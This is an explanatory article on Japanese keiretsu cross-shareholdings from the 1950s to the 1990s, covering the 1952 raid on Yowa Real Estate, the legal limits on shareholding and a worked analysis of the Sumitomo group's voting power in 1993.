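# Japanese keiretsu cross-shareholdings and the protection of managers from outside shareholders

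## Background: shares, takeovers and company groups in postwar Japan

A keiretsu is a group of Japanese companies tied together by shareholding, lending and trade. From the 1950s onward, the companies in these groups and the banks that lent to them bought small stakes in one another and kept them for decades, a practice called cross-shareholding. Each stake was usually too small to give control, but together they often came to more than half of a company's votes, and managers of friendly companies cast those votes. Lincoln and Shimotani (2009), in *Whither the Keiretsu, Japan's Business Networks*, write that the system was important from the 1950s to the early 2000s and is now mostly gone.

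Managers of a listed company usually have to take account of shareholders who care only about their return. Whether keiretsu cross-shareholdings freed Japanese managers from such shareholders, and how, depends partly on how shareholders discipline managers and partly on what Japanese law let companies do with shares.

### Votes, profits and takeovers

A share gives its owner a right to part of the company's profits (a cash-flow claim) and a vote at the shareholders' meeting. The meeting elects the directors, who choose the managers. Under current Japanese law, directors normally serve two years at most, and a majority of the votes present at a meeting can remove the board, as Kobayashi and Irome explain in *Share Buyback Rules under Japanese Corporate Law and Shareholders’ Return*.

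Franks, Mayer and Miyajima (2014), in *The Ownership of Japanese Corporations in the 20th Century*, define outside owners as investors whose only interest is the financial performance of their shares. They count families, directors, banks, insurers and other companies as inside owners, who also get something else from the connection, such as interest on loans or a steady flow of orders. A bank may accept a poor dividend from a good borrower, but a pension fund has no other income from the company to make up for one.

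Outside shareholders who are unhappy with a company's managers can vote against them, but someone with 0.1% of the votes has little reason to organise a campaign. Selling is easier, and it threatens the managers if the buyer wants control. In a hostile takeover, a bidder tries to gain control of a company against its managers' wishes. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares trading at ¥100, and a bidder believes that better managers would raise the price to ¥150. If the bidder offers ¥120, shareholders who sell gain ¥20 a share and the bidder expects to gain ¥30 a share. The bidder needs 501 shares to replace the board. Managers who let the share price fall make a takeover more profitable, so the threat of one can discipline them even when nobody bids.

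If 600 of those shares belong to holders who will not sell and who vote with the managers, the bidder can buy at most 400. It would lose every contested vote after paying ¥120 each for shares that still trade at ¥100. A bidder who foresees this will not make an offer, so the managers are highly insulated, meaning that they can ignore outside shareholders without losing their posts.

In greenmail, a raider who does not want the company buys a threatening stake in order to sell it back at a premium to the company or its allies. The remaining shareholders get no premium. Managers under threat can also look for a white squire, a friendly company that buys a block of shares to stop the takeover without taking control. Morck and Nakamura (2005), in *A Frog in a Well Knows Nothing of the Ocean*, interpret cross-shareholding as a variant of this defence in which many friendly companies each take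 a small piece of the block.

### The zaibatsu and their break-up

Before the war, the managers of Japan's largest businesses answered to rich families. Each family controlled a zaibatsu, a group of companies usually arranged in a pyramid. The family controlled the company at the top, which held controlling stakes in several others, and each of those controlled several more. Outside investors supplied the rest of the money at every level. Morck and Nakamura calculate that if each company sells just under half its shares to the public and uses its own capital to found two more, a family with ¥1 billion can control 31 companies with ¥17 billion of assets after five tiers. Real pyramids were less regular. In 1945 the Mitsui family owned about 64 percent of its top company, which owned on average 54 percent of the ten companies directly below it, and those ten owned a further 12 percent of one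 another. Mutual shareholdings thus already supplemented family control.

The families had lost much of their power before the US occupation of 1945 to 1952. Japan's wartime government took over setting dividends in 1939 and appointing managers in 1943. The families still legally owned their shares, and the occupation set out to end that too.

The occupation worked through a Japanese public body, the Holding Company Liquidation Commission, which took over the shares of 83 holding companies and 56 members of zaibatsu families, according to Masuo (増尾), in *日本の株式所有の歴史的構造（２）*, a history of Japanese share ownership. The families received mainly government bonds that they could not sell for ten years, and inflation made the bonds almost worthless. The occupation also purged the senior executives of zaibatsu firms. The shares awaiting sale, including those from other postwar programmes, such as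 shares that owners had handed over as tax, came to about 42 percent of all Japanese shares by face value at the end of 1946.

The rules for selling the stock were meant to spread ownership as widely as possible. A company's employees had first refusal, followed by people who lived near its offices and factories. The Commission was not to sell to anyone whose holding would then exceed 1 percent of the company. By March 1950 employees and local residents had taken 38.5 percent of the stock sold or otherwise disposed of. The number of shareholders in Japan rose from 1.7 million in 1945 to 4.2 million in 1950.

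Many of the new owners were poor and did not keep their shares. Employees typically sold once the stock exchanges reopened in May 1949, while companies were issuing large amounts of new stock. The Tokyo price index fell by about half between September 1949 and July 1950. Large companies were now cheap and had no controlling owner, and their managers owned hardly any of the shares.

### Who owned the shares in 1949 and 1950

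Morck and Nakamura, citing an earlier study by T. A. Bisson, report that individuals held 70 percent of the shares of typical Japanese corporations in 1949 and 1950. The stock exchanges' figures, which Masuo reproduces, support that number for 1949 but a lower one for 1950.

| Owner | Fiscal 1949 (%) | Fiscal 1950 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals and others | 69.1 | 61.3 |
| Securities firms | 12.6 | 11.9 |
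| Financial institutions | 9.9 | 12.6 |
| Other companies | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| Government | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Other companies' holdings almost doubled in one year, before the 1952 raid that Morck and Nakamura treat as the trigger for defensive purchases.

Even the 69 percent figure probably overstates how much stock independent shareholders held. Masuo describes companies that lent their employees the money to buy shares, had directors hold them by tacit agreement, or placed them under the names of securities firms. In effect, these companies held their own stock. Masuo says there was a good deal of this but gives no figure. The purpose was to keep management in control, so managers were already looking for friendly shareholders when ownership was at its most dispersed.

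### What the law allowed

Those managers used borrowed names because the Commercial Code, from 1899 until 2001, barred a company in principle from buying its own shares. Legislators added exceptions from 1938 onward, for instance where a company meant to cancel the shares or acquired them in a merger, but never one for fending off a raider. The occupation rewrote much of company law but kept the ban. Yoshimoto (1995), in *1994 Company Law Amendment Regarding the Acquisition by a Company of Its Own Shares*, gives the reasons for it. Buybacks could drain money that creditors relied on, favour some shareholders over others, and help insiders manipulate the share price. They could also let directors under attack buy votes with the company's money, without spending or risking their own.

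Because a Japanese company could not buy its own shares, friendly companies had to pay off greenmailers and buy up loose shares for it. But shareholdings between friendly companies could reproduce much of what the ban was meant to prevent. Suppose company A pays ¥1 billion for new shares in company B, and B pays ¥1 billion for new shares in A. Each has its money back, yet A's managers now vote a block of B and B's managers vote a block of A. The law dealt with the extreme case, in which the buyer is the company's own subsidiary. According to *子会社による親会社の株式取得* (Hashimoto 橋元, 1982), most lawyers already thought it unlawful for a wholly owned subsidiary to buy its parent's shares, but they disagreed about subsidiaries that the parent owned only 80 or 90 percent of. A revision of the Code then prohibited such purchases, in principle, wherever the parent held more than half. This prohibition did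 not apply to two companies that each held a few percent of the other.

As first enacted in 1947, the Anti-Monopoly Law prohibited holding companies, barred non-financial companies from acquiring shares in other companies, and capped a financial institution's stake in any one company at 5 percent. In October 1948 Japan's Fair Trade Commission told the occupation authorities that some ¥85 billion of securities needed buyers, most of whom would have to be individuals, and that impoverished households could not absorb so much. A 1949 amendment let non-financial companies own shares in one another if they were not competitors and the purchase did not substantially restrict competition. The ban on pure holding companies, whose main business is to control other companies through their shares, lasted until 1997 (Thorson and Siegfanz, *The 1997 Deregulation of Japan's Holding Companies*, 1999), so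 nobody could rebuild a zaibatsu from the top down during those fifty years.

The cap on a bank's stake in a company rose to 10 percent in 1953 and returned to 5 percent in 1987. At 5 percent, ten banks together could hold at most half of a company's shares, so a friendly majority required many shareholders. Morck and Nakamura doubt that the cap restrained banks much, since banks could often vote additional shares through affiliated insurance and trust companies. Still, the cap helps explain why the typical stake was small.

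### The groups that formed

Two kinds of keiretsu grew up within these limits. A horizontal keiretsu links companies in many industries around a large bank. Three of the six horizontal groups, Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo, reunited companies from the old zaibatsu. Banks assembled the other three, the looser Fuyo, Sanwa and Dai-Ichi Kangyo groups, in the 1960s and early 1970s. A vertical keiretsu joins a manufacturer to its suppliers and distributors. The two kinds overlap, as with Toyota, which heads its own vertical group and also belongs, somewhat loosely, to the Mitsui group.

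The heads of a horizontal group's core companies met regularly in a presidents' club. Mitsubishi's began as a Friday lunch in June 1946, immediately after the family council that had run the zaibatsu was abolished. The clubs kept their deliberations private and members described them as social gatherings, so it is hard to establish what, if anything, they decided. Lincoln and Shimotani nonetheless treat a seat in a club as the clearest sign that a company belonged to a group. Membership is less clear for companies outside the clubs, and published lists of keiretsu members depend on somewhat arbitrary cut-offs.

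A company's main bank was its leading lender and usually a shareholder too. It was expected to lead any rescue of the company, and it could sometimes push out a manager. The relationship could continue after the lending ended. Even when Toyota had no bank debt, it regarded Mitsui Bank as its main bank.

A stable shareholder is one that managers expect to support them and to keep its shares even if a raider offers to buy them. The shares that a company's stable shareholders own make up its friendly block. According to Morck and Nakamura, the securities firm that served a group usually kept the members' share certificates in its vault. This made a member's promise not to sell believable, because the securities firm would know of any sale and would tell the company that had issued the shares.

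### Reciprocal and one-way holdings

A company's stable shareholders need not be firms whose shares it owns in return. For example, a company might have 100 shares, with 12 held by firms in which it also owns shares, 40 by banks, insurers and customers in which it owns nothing, and 48 by the public. The reciprocal holdings are 12 percent, but the friendly block may be as large as 52 percent. The difference hardly matters to a raider, since none of the 52 shares is for sale, but the two groups have different reasons for not selling. A reciprocal holder that sells can expect its partner to sell in return, which leaves its own managers exposed. A one-way holder does not face this risk, so its loyalty has to rest on something else, most obviously the loans or orders it wants to keep.

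Statistics on Japanese ownership often combine cross-shareholdings with one-way holdings, so they don't show how many shares companies held in each other. In a passage on cross-shareholding, Yoshimoto says that other companies held over 70 percent of the shares of all listed companies in the mid-1990s, but that figure includes one-way holdings. Franks and colleagues measure inside ownership, which is also broader than cross-shareholding. In their sample of large companies, it rose from 22 percent in 1950 to 56 percent in 1974.

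A large block of shares in friendly hands does not prove that anyone built it as a defence. Morck and Nakamura think its main purpose was to protect managers. Franks and colleagues disagree. They point to banks and suppliers that took shares from troubled borrowers in place of debts during the 1950s, and to later sales of stock that two rescue bodies had bought to prop up the market. At one textile company, Oumi-Silk, inside ownership rose from 4 percent to over 60 percent after such a debt swap in 1955. A bank that acquired shares through a bad loan can refuse to sell to a raider just as firmly as one that bought them for defence, but it is harder to establish that it would refuse and that managers could count on it.

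## The 1952 raid on Yowa Real Estate and the first defensive shareholdings

In 1952 a stock-market raider bought a large stake in Yowa Real Estate, a small company that owned part of Tokyo's main business district. Companies from the former Mitsubishi zaibatsu jointly bought him out. The rescue was expensive, and it led Japanese executives to consider placing shares with friendly shareholders before a raider appeared.

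### Yowa and its land

Before the war, Mitsubishi's parent company owned most of the red-brick offices in Marunouchi, the district beside Tokyo station, and its subsidiary Mitsubishi Estate ran them under contract. When the occupation's programme to break up the zaibatsu dissolved the parent company in January 1950, two new companies, Yowa and Kanto, took over this property. Yowa had about 8.7 hectares of land, according to figures from Mitsubishi Estate's official history that Kikkawa (橘川) reprints in *高度成長期の三菱地所と三井不動産*. Mitsubishi Estate owned the sites of only three of its Marunouchi buildings and rented the rest of its land there from Yowa and Kanto. Anyone who gained control of Yowa would therefore become a landlord to Mitsubishi Estate.

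Morck and Nakamura give the market price of Yowa's shares as ¥240. At that price, all 720,000 shares would have cost ¥173 million. By April 1953 Yowa's buildings were earning ¥12.7 million a month in rent, so the whole company would have cost less than 14 months' rent. The shares look very cheap, although this comparison ignores debts and running costs.

### The raid

The fullest account of the raid comes from a Mr Nakada, who ran Mitsubishi Estate's general affairs department in 1952 and later became the company's president. Its official history drew on his recollections, and Kikkawa quotes that history at length. When rumours of heavy buying began, Yowa's president consulted the head of Yamaichi Securities, who thought that selling 5,000 shares would calm the market. Yowa's side offered 3,000, and the buyers took them all. The price passed ¥1,000 and reached ¥1,600 on 3 September.

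The raider was Kyujiro Fujinami, a former security guard at the Tokyo Stock Exchange. (The official history gives his surname as 藤綱, normally read Fujitsuna.) One of his allies was a well-known sokaiya, a person who extracts money from companies by threatening to disrupt their shareholders' meetings. According to Morck and Nakamura, Fujinami held 250,000 shares, or 35 percent of the company, and demanded seats on the board. The official history puts his group's holding at 150,000 to 160,000 shares, a little over 20 percent.

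Nakada remembered that the executives of Yowa and Kanto did not see how serious the raid was. Mitsubishi Estate's executives did, because they expected to merge with both companies one day. The Mitsubishi companies debated what to do, with Mitsubishi Bank at the centre. Some wanted to fight the raiders, and others wanted to pay them off at once.

The second view won, partly because the raiders had fallen out. One faction wanted to push up the share price and sell at a profit, while the other wanted to take over the company. Mitsubishi's negotiators won over the faction that wanted to sell.

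Yowa could not legally buy its own shares, so allied companies bought them with money lent by Mitsubishi Bank. Each company bought 10,000 shares at ¥1,600. Morck and Nakamura note that dividing the shares into small blocks also ensured that the buyers complied with the Anti-Monopoly Law. In April 1953 Mitsubishi Estate merged with Yowa and Kanto, and the allied companies became stable shareholders of the combined company.

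### What the buyout cost

The Shashi's *Split into three by the dissolution of the zaibatsu*, a web page based on company records, reports that eight Mitsubishi companies paid a different price, "more than ¥800 a share". The sources disagree about both the price and the number of shares, so the possible totals range from ¥120 million to ¥400 million.

| Shares bought from the raiders | Cost at ¥800 | Cost at ¥1,600 |
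|---|---|---|
| 150,000–160,000 (official history) | ¥120–128 million | ¥240–256 million |
| 250,000 (Morck and Nakamura) | ¥200 million | ¥400 million |

The best-supported figures are ¥1,600 a share and a total of about ¥250 million. Nakada worked for Mitsubishi Estate at the time, and his numbers agree with one another, although the official history appeared forty years later. Morck and Nakamura give the same price. The Shashi carries a warning that its data include estimates and machine-processed figures, and its account is hard to reconcile with the smaller shareholding, because eight companies taking 10,000 shares each would have bought only about half of those shares. It also puts the total at "several hundred million yen", which 160,000 shares at a little over ¥800 would not reach.

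If Yowa's shares were trading at ¥1,600 on 3 September, the ¥240 given as the market price was probably the price before the raid. The Mitsubishi companies would then have paid roughly the going rate, which the raiders' buying had pushed to almost seven times its earlier level. On 155,000 shares, the difference between the two prices comes to about ¥210 million.

### Two companies without ready allies

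No former zaibatsu backed the department store Shirokiya when Hideki Yokoi tried to take it over in 1953. Yokoi had made his money from dealings with the occupation headquarters and, allegedly, on the black market. According to Morck and Nakamura, he bought more than 40 percent of Shirokiya's shares, called a shareholders' meeting and won control of the board. Shirokiya sued, and four days later he lost control. Yokoi asked Keita Goto, the head of the Tokyu group, to mediate. Goto's group became involved in the business, and Shirokiya's main property eventually became part of a Tokyu department store.

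Nobody bought Yokoi out before he joined the board, and the lawsuit that removed him did not keep Shirokiya independent. The comparison with Yowa is rough, because Yokoi had a larger stake and some of Yowa's raiders had only ever wanted to sell their shares. Still, other managers had reason to worry, and Yokoi went on to raid oil companies, sugar refiners, a shipping line and the Imperial Hotel.

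Mitsui Real Estate had tried to protect itself earlier. When its shares went on public sale in September 1949, its managers secured about 30 percent of them to keep out raiders, according to Kikkawa. The company could not safely hold the shares itself because it was banned from buying its own stock, and setting up a separate company to hold them would have broken the ban on holding companies. Two of its directors and the president of an affiliate therefore held them as individuals.

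They recorded the purchase in the books of an outside firm with links to the affiliate's president, and the shares became security for large loans that had nothing to do with Mitsui Real Estate. The company spent years getting them back from the lenders. It could not use them to support its own borrowing, and it later blamed this, along with tight credit and occupation rules, for not buying building land in postwar Tokyo while land was plentiful. Other Mitsui companies took the shares around 1959. By then Mitsubishi Estate, which had settled its own problem in 1953, was a much larger landlord, though it had started with far more property.

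### Buying in advance

Morck and Nakamura write that top executives are thought to have learned from the Yowa raid how to prevent another. If each former Mitsubishi company owned a few shares in every other, their presidents could together outvote any raider, and nobody would have to pay greenmail.

The saving could be large. At ¥240 a share, just over half of Yowa would have cost about ¥86 million, a third of what the Mitsubishi companies later paid for roughly a fifth of it. Their own buying would have raised the price and reduced the saving. But companies that bought one another's new shares would have received much of the money back.

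A company could not pay for its own protection. A Mitsubishi chemical company that bought shares in Mitsubishi Estate helped protect Mitsubishi Estate's managers but tied up its own cash. It gained protection only if other companies bought its shares, and each of them would have preferred somebody else to pay. The presidents' clubs helped because their members met regularly and could return favours. Morck and Nakamura credit the clubs with making joint defence possible. The clubs kept their discussions private, so the best evidence for this is the Yowa rescue, in which the companies argued about a common response and then shared the cost.

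Mitsubishi's presidents had been meeting since 1946. Morck and Nakamura date the start of Sumitomo's meetings to 1949 and Mitsui's to around 1950. In a later part of his history of share ownership, Masuo dates the Mitsubishi presidents' club to 1954 and the Mitsui club to 1961, perhaps because he counts from their formal establishment.

According to his figures, members of the Mitsubishi group held 9.6 percent of the group's combined stock in 1954 and 19.1 percent in 1963. The later figure is somewhat inflated because it includes shares that Mitsubishi's trust bank held for investment funds. In the Mitsui group, the proportion rose only from 8.9 percent to 9.3 percent over the same period. Raiders had also gone after Mitsui companies, including Mitsui Real Estate and the insurer Taisho Marine, so the threat alone cannot explain why Mitsubishi moved so much faster. Mitsubishi had an older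 club and a bank that had already financed one rescue, which probably helped.

### The second wave

In the 1960s Fuji Bank and Sanwa Bank began to build groups that did not come from a single zaibatsu, although Fuji's group, Fuyo, included some companies from the old Yasuda zaibatsu. Dai-Ichi Kangyo Bank, formed in 1971 by the merger of two older banks, later built its own group. Masuo dates the Fuyo presidents' club to 1966, Sanwa's to 1967 and Dai-Ichi Kangyo's to 1978.

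Many of the shares became available because of a stock-market crisis. From 1963, small savers withdrew their money from investment trusts, the funds through which they had bought shares, and the trusts had to sell. To support prices, fourteen banks and four securities firms founded Japan Joint Securities in January 1964, and securities firms formed the Japan Securities Holding Association a year later. The Bank of Japan lent to both through an intermediary. Together the two bodies bought ¥422 billion of shares, which they sold between December 1965 and January 1971.

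To keep these shares from flooding back onto the market, the Association tried to place them with banks, insurers, affiliated companies and employees, and it consulted the issuing companies. Of the ¥241 billion of stock that had come from investment trusts, banks took 34 percent, life insurers 18 percent and affiliated companies 17 percent, according to Masuo. Fuji Bank bought more than any other bank, and Masuo infers that it wanted to strengthen the still loose Fuyo group.

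Whatever officials intended, the state gave substantial support to stable shareholding. Central-bank loans helped move shares out of investment trusts, and managers then had a say in who would own them. After the crisis, the Ministry of Finance also pressed the trusts and the securities firms, which had been large owners with little reason to protect managers, to hold fewer shares.

Japan joined the OECD, a group of industrial economies, in April 1964. Membership obliged it to lift its controls on foreign investment over time, which it did in five steps between 1967 and 1973. At first, a single foreign investor could buy up to 5 percent of an existing Japanese company without official permission, and all foreigners together could buy up to 15 percent. By 1971 the limits were 10 and 25 percent. The fifth step, in 1973, removed the limits in most industries.

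Carmakers were the first to prepare. Toyota began placing its shares with friendly holders in 1966, first banks and insurers, then steelmakers and parts suppliers. In 1967 it estimated that friendly holders owned just over 60 percent of its shares, and it was aiming for 70 percent. Its chairman, Taizo Ishida, did not consider even financial institutions completely stable shareholders. He had asked them to tell Toyota before they sold, so that companies in the Toyota group could buy the shares.

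Nissan said that friendly shareholders held close to 65 percent of its stock, and it expected to pass 70 percent with shares from the two rescue bodies. At Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, the friendly portion rose from 30 to 50 percent in about a year. Each company decided for itself which shareholders to count as friendly, so the figures are better evidence of what managers believed than of how the holders would have behaved in a takeover.

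By 1971 managers were worried about Japanese raiders as well. Masuo describes several large purchases around that time, including the shipping company Sanko's purchase of shares in its rival Japan Line. None ended in a takeover. As at Yowa, the target's side took the shares back and then placed them with new stable shareholders.

### Was defence the main motive?

Morck and Nakamura think that takeover defence was the main motive in both waves. Many writers have attributed the second wave more specifically to fear of foreign takeovers. In one version of this account, a 1971 law on takeover bids and a 1972 bid by the American company Bendix for part of a small Japanese firm frightened hundreds of companies into buying one another's shares, with unofficial encouragement from the Ministry of Finance. Weinstein (1996), in *Foreign Direct Investment and Keiretsu*, argues that this account is mostly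 wrong.

Weinstein points out that much of the rise in corporate shareholding came between 1965 and 1971, before either event. Foreigners' share of the market grew by less than one percentage point over the period, while Japanese corporations bought another 11 percent of it. Corporations already owned 55 percent of all shares in 1966, and he asks why managers should have felt exposed at that level and safe at 66 percent. He also doubts that Japanese companies were tempting targets, because Tokyo shares returned about 100 percentage points more than the S&P 500 between 1965 and 1975.

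Toyota started in 1966, and the first step of liberalisation came in 1967. This timing fits a fear of liberalisation much better than it fits the law or the Bendix bid, which it rules out as the main cause. Foreigners unsurprisingly bought little, because until 1973 they could not take a majority of an existing company without permission. Managers were therefore preparing for a threat that this rule still limited.

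Some companies were also well below the national average of 55 percent, such as Toyo Kogyo, which counted only 30 percent of its shares as safe. Ishida's doubts about the banks explain why a manager might want well over half of the shares to be safe. Weinstein's point about returns is harder to answer. Purchases by friendly companies left fewer shares in circulation and may have pushed prices up, but this probably does not explain the whole gap.

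Weinstein's own explanation starts with the tax rules, which let households deduct part of their life insurance premiums from taxable income and gave them few other tax-free ways to invest. In 1961, when most taxpayers earned less than ¥500,000 a year, someone who paid ¥60,000 into an insurance-type pension plan could deduct half of it. Households put large amounts of savings into the insurers, which bought shares.

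That explains where the insurers' money came from, but not why they would refuse to sell to a raider. Weinstein argues that regulation kept insurers from competing on price, so they competed for corporate customers by holding the customers' shares and promising not to trade them. Consistent with this, most presidents' club members in a 1993 survey bought the bulk of their property and casualty insurance from the insurer that owned the largest stake in them. If Weinstein is right, the insurers held shares to win business, but this worked only because their customers' managers valued protection. His account therefore supports the defence theory more than he suggests.

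Cheap finance became a separate motive a little later. From about 1968, companies began to issue new shares at the market price. To raise ¥1 billion, a company must issue 10 million shares at ¥100 but only 5 million at ¥200. Masuo describes companies placing existing shares with friends to make the rest scarce, then issuing new shares at the higher price and placing many of those with friends too. In his account, the first motive was defence against foreigners, followed by defence against domestic raiders and then the wish for a high share price.

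Franks and colleagues describe a different arrangement in the 1970s, in which fast-growing companies sold new shares to favoured investors at a discount. The discount would have benefited those investors at the expense of other shareholders. Both practices could have occurred in the same share issue, with favoured investors first helping to raise the price and then buying slightly below it.

Defenders of cross-shareholding put more weight on trade. Hara and Inokuma (2026), in *株式持ち合いはコーポレートガバナンスの旧弊なのか*, credit it with supporting long-term business relationships, steady research and risk sharing since the 1950s. *株式持ち合いとメインバンクの役割と機能およびその変化* (2024) lists stable trade among the expected benefits, along with cheaper capital and protection from hostile takeovers. However, shareholders did not necessarily buy the shares for these benefits.

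The pattern of holdings gives some support to trade as a motive. When affiliated companies took shares from the Securities Holding Association, some of the resulting cross-shareholdings were between companies in different groups. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Oji Paper, a Mitsui company, took 2.5 million shares in each other. Such pairs look more like business partners than members of one defensive alliance. But Weinstein found that in 1993 manufacturers in the Mitsui group held each other's shares in only 8 of 88 possible cases, while all of them owned shares in the group's financial companies. In that group, ties with lenders and insurers evidently mattered more than trade between manufacturers.

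Defence best explains the Yowa purchases and the carmakers' campaigns of 1966 and 1967, because the managers involved gave it as their reason. It does not explain the whole rise in corporate shareholding. Without the crash of 1964 and 1965 there would have been far fewer shares to place, and without the tax rules the insurers would have had less money to buy them. Even within the Mitsubishi group, purchases did not always follow defensive need. Between 1963 and 1973 the members' holdings in one another rose from 19 to 26 percent of their combined stock, but their combined stake in Mitsubishi Estate, the company they had paid off Fujinami to protect, fell from 26 to 19 percent.

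## The Sumitomo group in 1993: how small stakes added up to control

In 1993 twenty companies belonged to the presidents' club of the Sumitomo group. They owned shares in one another in about four-fifths of the possible cases, although roughly half of those stakes were smaller than 1 percent. For each member that had shares, the other members together held between 17 and 48 percent of them. Iwai (1999), in *Persons, Things and Corporations*, prints the full table of holdings and a simple calculation of how small such stakes can be and still add up to a majority.

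### The arithmetic of small stakes

Suppose that n companies each own a fraction s of every other company in their group. No company owns its own shares, so each has n − 1 shareholders inside the group, which together own (n − 1)s of it. Twelve companies with 5 percent stakes therefore hold 11 × 5 = 55 percent of every member, and fifty-two companies with stakes of only 1 percent hold 51 percent. With one company fewer, either group would hold exactly half of each member, which is not a majority.

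Iwai uses these figures to argue that legal limits on shareholding cannot stop companies that are determined to own one another. Two companies that each held most of the other's shares would break Japan's ban on subsidiaries owning shares in their parents. French law goes further and bars a company from owning shares in any company that holds more than 10 percent of it. A 5 percent stake breaks neither rule and stays within Japan's cap on bank shareholdings. In Iwai's view, the members of such a group in effect own themselves.

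Dividing a block of shares into small stakes does not make it cheaper. If the twelve companies have the same market value, each has to own shares worth 55 percent of that value, whether it spreads them across the group or holds them all in one partner.

The companies in real groups also differed greatly in size, and a mining company cannot easily afford 5 percent of a large bank. In 1993 Sumitomo Bank owned 4.8 percent of Sumitomo Coal Mining, while the mining company's stake in the bank was so small that it is rounded to zero in the table.

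### What the twenty companies owned

Each of the twenty companies would have needed to own about 2.6 percent of every other for the group to hold a majority of each member's shares. The average stake calculated from Iwai's table was 1.5 percent, and the group held 29 percent of the average member's shares.

The electronics maker NEC was fairly typical. Eighteen of the other nineteen companies in the group together owned 26.4 percent of its shares. Sumitomo Life, an insurer, had 6.8 percent, Sumitomo Bank 5.0, Sumitomo Trust Bank 4.8 and Sumitomo Marine Insurance 2.6. The trading company Sumitomo Corporation and the cable maker Sumitomo Electric had 2.2 percent each. These six held 23.6 percent, and the remaining twelve held less than 3 percent between them.

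The pattern was similar across the group. The two banks and two insurers accounted for nearly 60 percent of the holdings in the table. Sumitomo Corporation's stakes averaged about 2 percent, and the industrial companies' stakes averaged only about half a percent, excluding two large ones. Sumitomo Chemical owned 21.6 percent of the plastics maker Sumitomo Bakelite, and Sumitomo Metals owned 23.3 percent of Sumitomo Light Metals, which Iwai describes as essentially its subsidiary. The group held 48.2 percent of each company, but without these two stakes it would have held 26.6 percent of Sumitomo Bakelite and 24.9 percent of Sumitomo Light Metals, close to its share of NEC.

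Sumitomo Bank's stakes in the other members ranged from 3.3 to 5.0 percent and averaged 4.4 percent, close to the legal limit of 5 percent for banks. Weinstein found that in 1972, when the limit was 10 percent, the large city banks had reached it in only 3 of 124 possible cases among presidents' club members. In 1977 the legislature decided to return the banks' limit to 5 percent and gave them ten years to comply, while insurers kept their limit of 10 percent. According to Van Uytsel (2025), in *Common Ownership*, the legislature acted after Japan's Fair Trade Commission found that banks were among the top three shareholders of the major listed companies.

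Sumitomo Trust Bank is listed as holding more than 5 percent of 14 companies, including 10 percent of Sumitomo Metal Mining. These figures probably include shares it held for clients. If so, the group could rely on the votes on those shares only where the clients left voting to the trust bank.

Sumitomo's core companies held more of one another's shares than those in most other groups. Iwai cites Fair Trade Commission figures for 1989, when the average holding was 27.5 percent in the Sumitomo group, 35.5 percent in the Mitsubishi group, and between 14.6 and 19.5 percent in the other four groups.

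### The insurer that nobody could own

Sumitomo Life owned between 2.3 and 8.9 percent of every other company in the table, but none of them owned any of Sumitomo Life. Iwai explains that it was a mutual company, which belongs to its policyholders and issues no shares. Sixteen of the twenty Japanese life insurers founded before 1975 were mutual companies.

A raider could not buy Sumitomo Life, so its managers needed no friendly shareholders, and the other members could not secure its loyalty by holding its shares. Its holdings in them were therefore one-way, and made up a fifth of the holdings in the table. Without them, the group's stake in NEC falls from 26.4 to 19.6 percent, and its stake in Sumitomo Bank from 19.3 to 13.2 percent. A good part of the friendly block was therefore not cross-shareholding in the strict sense, even in a group well known for the practice.

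### Winning a vote with a quarter of the shares

The group did not hold a majority of any of its core companies. But only the votes cast count at a shareholders' meeting, and many small shareholders never vote.

If all the Sumitomo companies vote with NEC's managers and 60 percent of the other shares are voted, then for every 100 shares the group casts 26.4 votes and other shareholders cast 44.2. The managers need just over 35.3 of these 70.6 votes to win. They must therefore get about 9 votes from outside the group, or 20 percent of those cast by other shareholders, while their opponents need about 80 percent.

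More generally, let f be the friendly block as a fraction of all shares and t the turnout among the rest. The managers need more than this fraction of the other votes:

½ − f ÷ [2t(1 − f)]

The result falls to zero when f reaches t/(1 + t), which is 37.5 percent at a turnout of 60 percent. Above that level, the friendly block wins an ordinary vote even if every other shareholder who votes opposes it. The table applies the formula to seven of the companies. The last column shows what proportion of the shares held outside the group a bidder would have to buy to own half the company.

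| Company | Held by the group (%) | Other votes managers need at 60% turnout (%) | Other shares a bidder needs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo Real Estate | 17.2 | 33 | 60 |
| Sumitomo Bank | 19.3 | 30 | 62 |
| NEC | 26.4 | 20 | 68 |
| Sumitomo Corporation | 32.8 | 9 | 74 |
| Sumitomo Storage | 38.5 | none | 81 |
| Sumitomo Bakelite | 48.2 | none | 97 |
| Sumitomo Light Metals | 48.2 | none | 97 |

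A smaller block can prevent major changes, because mergers and amendments to a company's articles need two-thirds of the votes cast. If holders of 60 percent of the other shares vote, a block of just over 23 percent can veto these changes. The group held at least that much of 15 of its 19 companies that had issued shares.

These results assume that the group votes together and that many other shareholders don't vote. The first assumption is reasonable for the period. Nomura (2024), a securities firm, writes that holders of cross-shareholdings historically saw little need to vote against a company's proposals, since they held the shares for the business relationship. The turnout of 60 percent is only an example. More shareholders would vote in a serious dispute, and if all of them did, NEC's managers would need 32 percent of the votes outside the group instead of 20 percent.

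Shareholder apathy also protects managers much less against a takeover. Someone who ignores the annual meeting may still accept a good price for their shares. To own half of NEC, a bidder would need to buy 68 percent of the shares held outside the group, which would be difficult but not impossible.

Weinstein makes a similar point about the Mitsui group. In 1993 the group held less than 20 percent of 15 of the 25 members that had issued shares, and no more than 40 percent of any. He doubts that members had what another writer called "unassailable control" of one another when outsiders to the group typically held about 80 percent. He is right that the group's stakes alone did not provide such control, but the outsiders included many banks, insurers and customers, few of which were likely to side with a raider.

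### Friends outside the group

In a survey published in 1993, the Fuji Research Institute asked listed companies about these other friendly shareholders. Iwai reproduces the answers of 586 companies. On average, 23.4 percent of a company's shares belonged to companies in which it also owned shares, and 61.0 percent belonged to shareholders it regarded as stable.

Stable holdings made up more than half of the shares at 84 percent of the companies, while reciprocal holdings did so at only 9 percent. The shareholders that respondents counted as stable were mostly banks, insurers and other companies, but about 15 percent were individuals.

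The Sumitomo group held 26.4 percent of NEC. If NEC had resembled the average company in the survey, friendly shareholders outside the group would have owned another 35 percent, and a bidder could have bought at most 39 percent. The group's stake would then have been less than half of the shares in friendly hands.

The 61 percent figure reflects what managers believed, and they may have overestimated how many of their shares were in stable hands. *Are cross-shareholdings of Japanese corporations dissolving?* (Okabe 2001) uses estimates by the research institute of Nippon Life, a large insurer. These put stable holdings at 37.9 percent of the stock market's value in 1999, down about 8 percentage points since 1987, which implies a starting level of around 46 percent. Reciprocal holdings made up 17 to 18 percent of the market until about 1994. Both figures are lower than the survey's, partly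 because they weight companies by market value, while the survey weights them equally.

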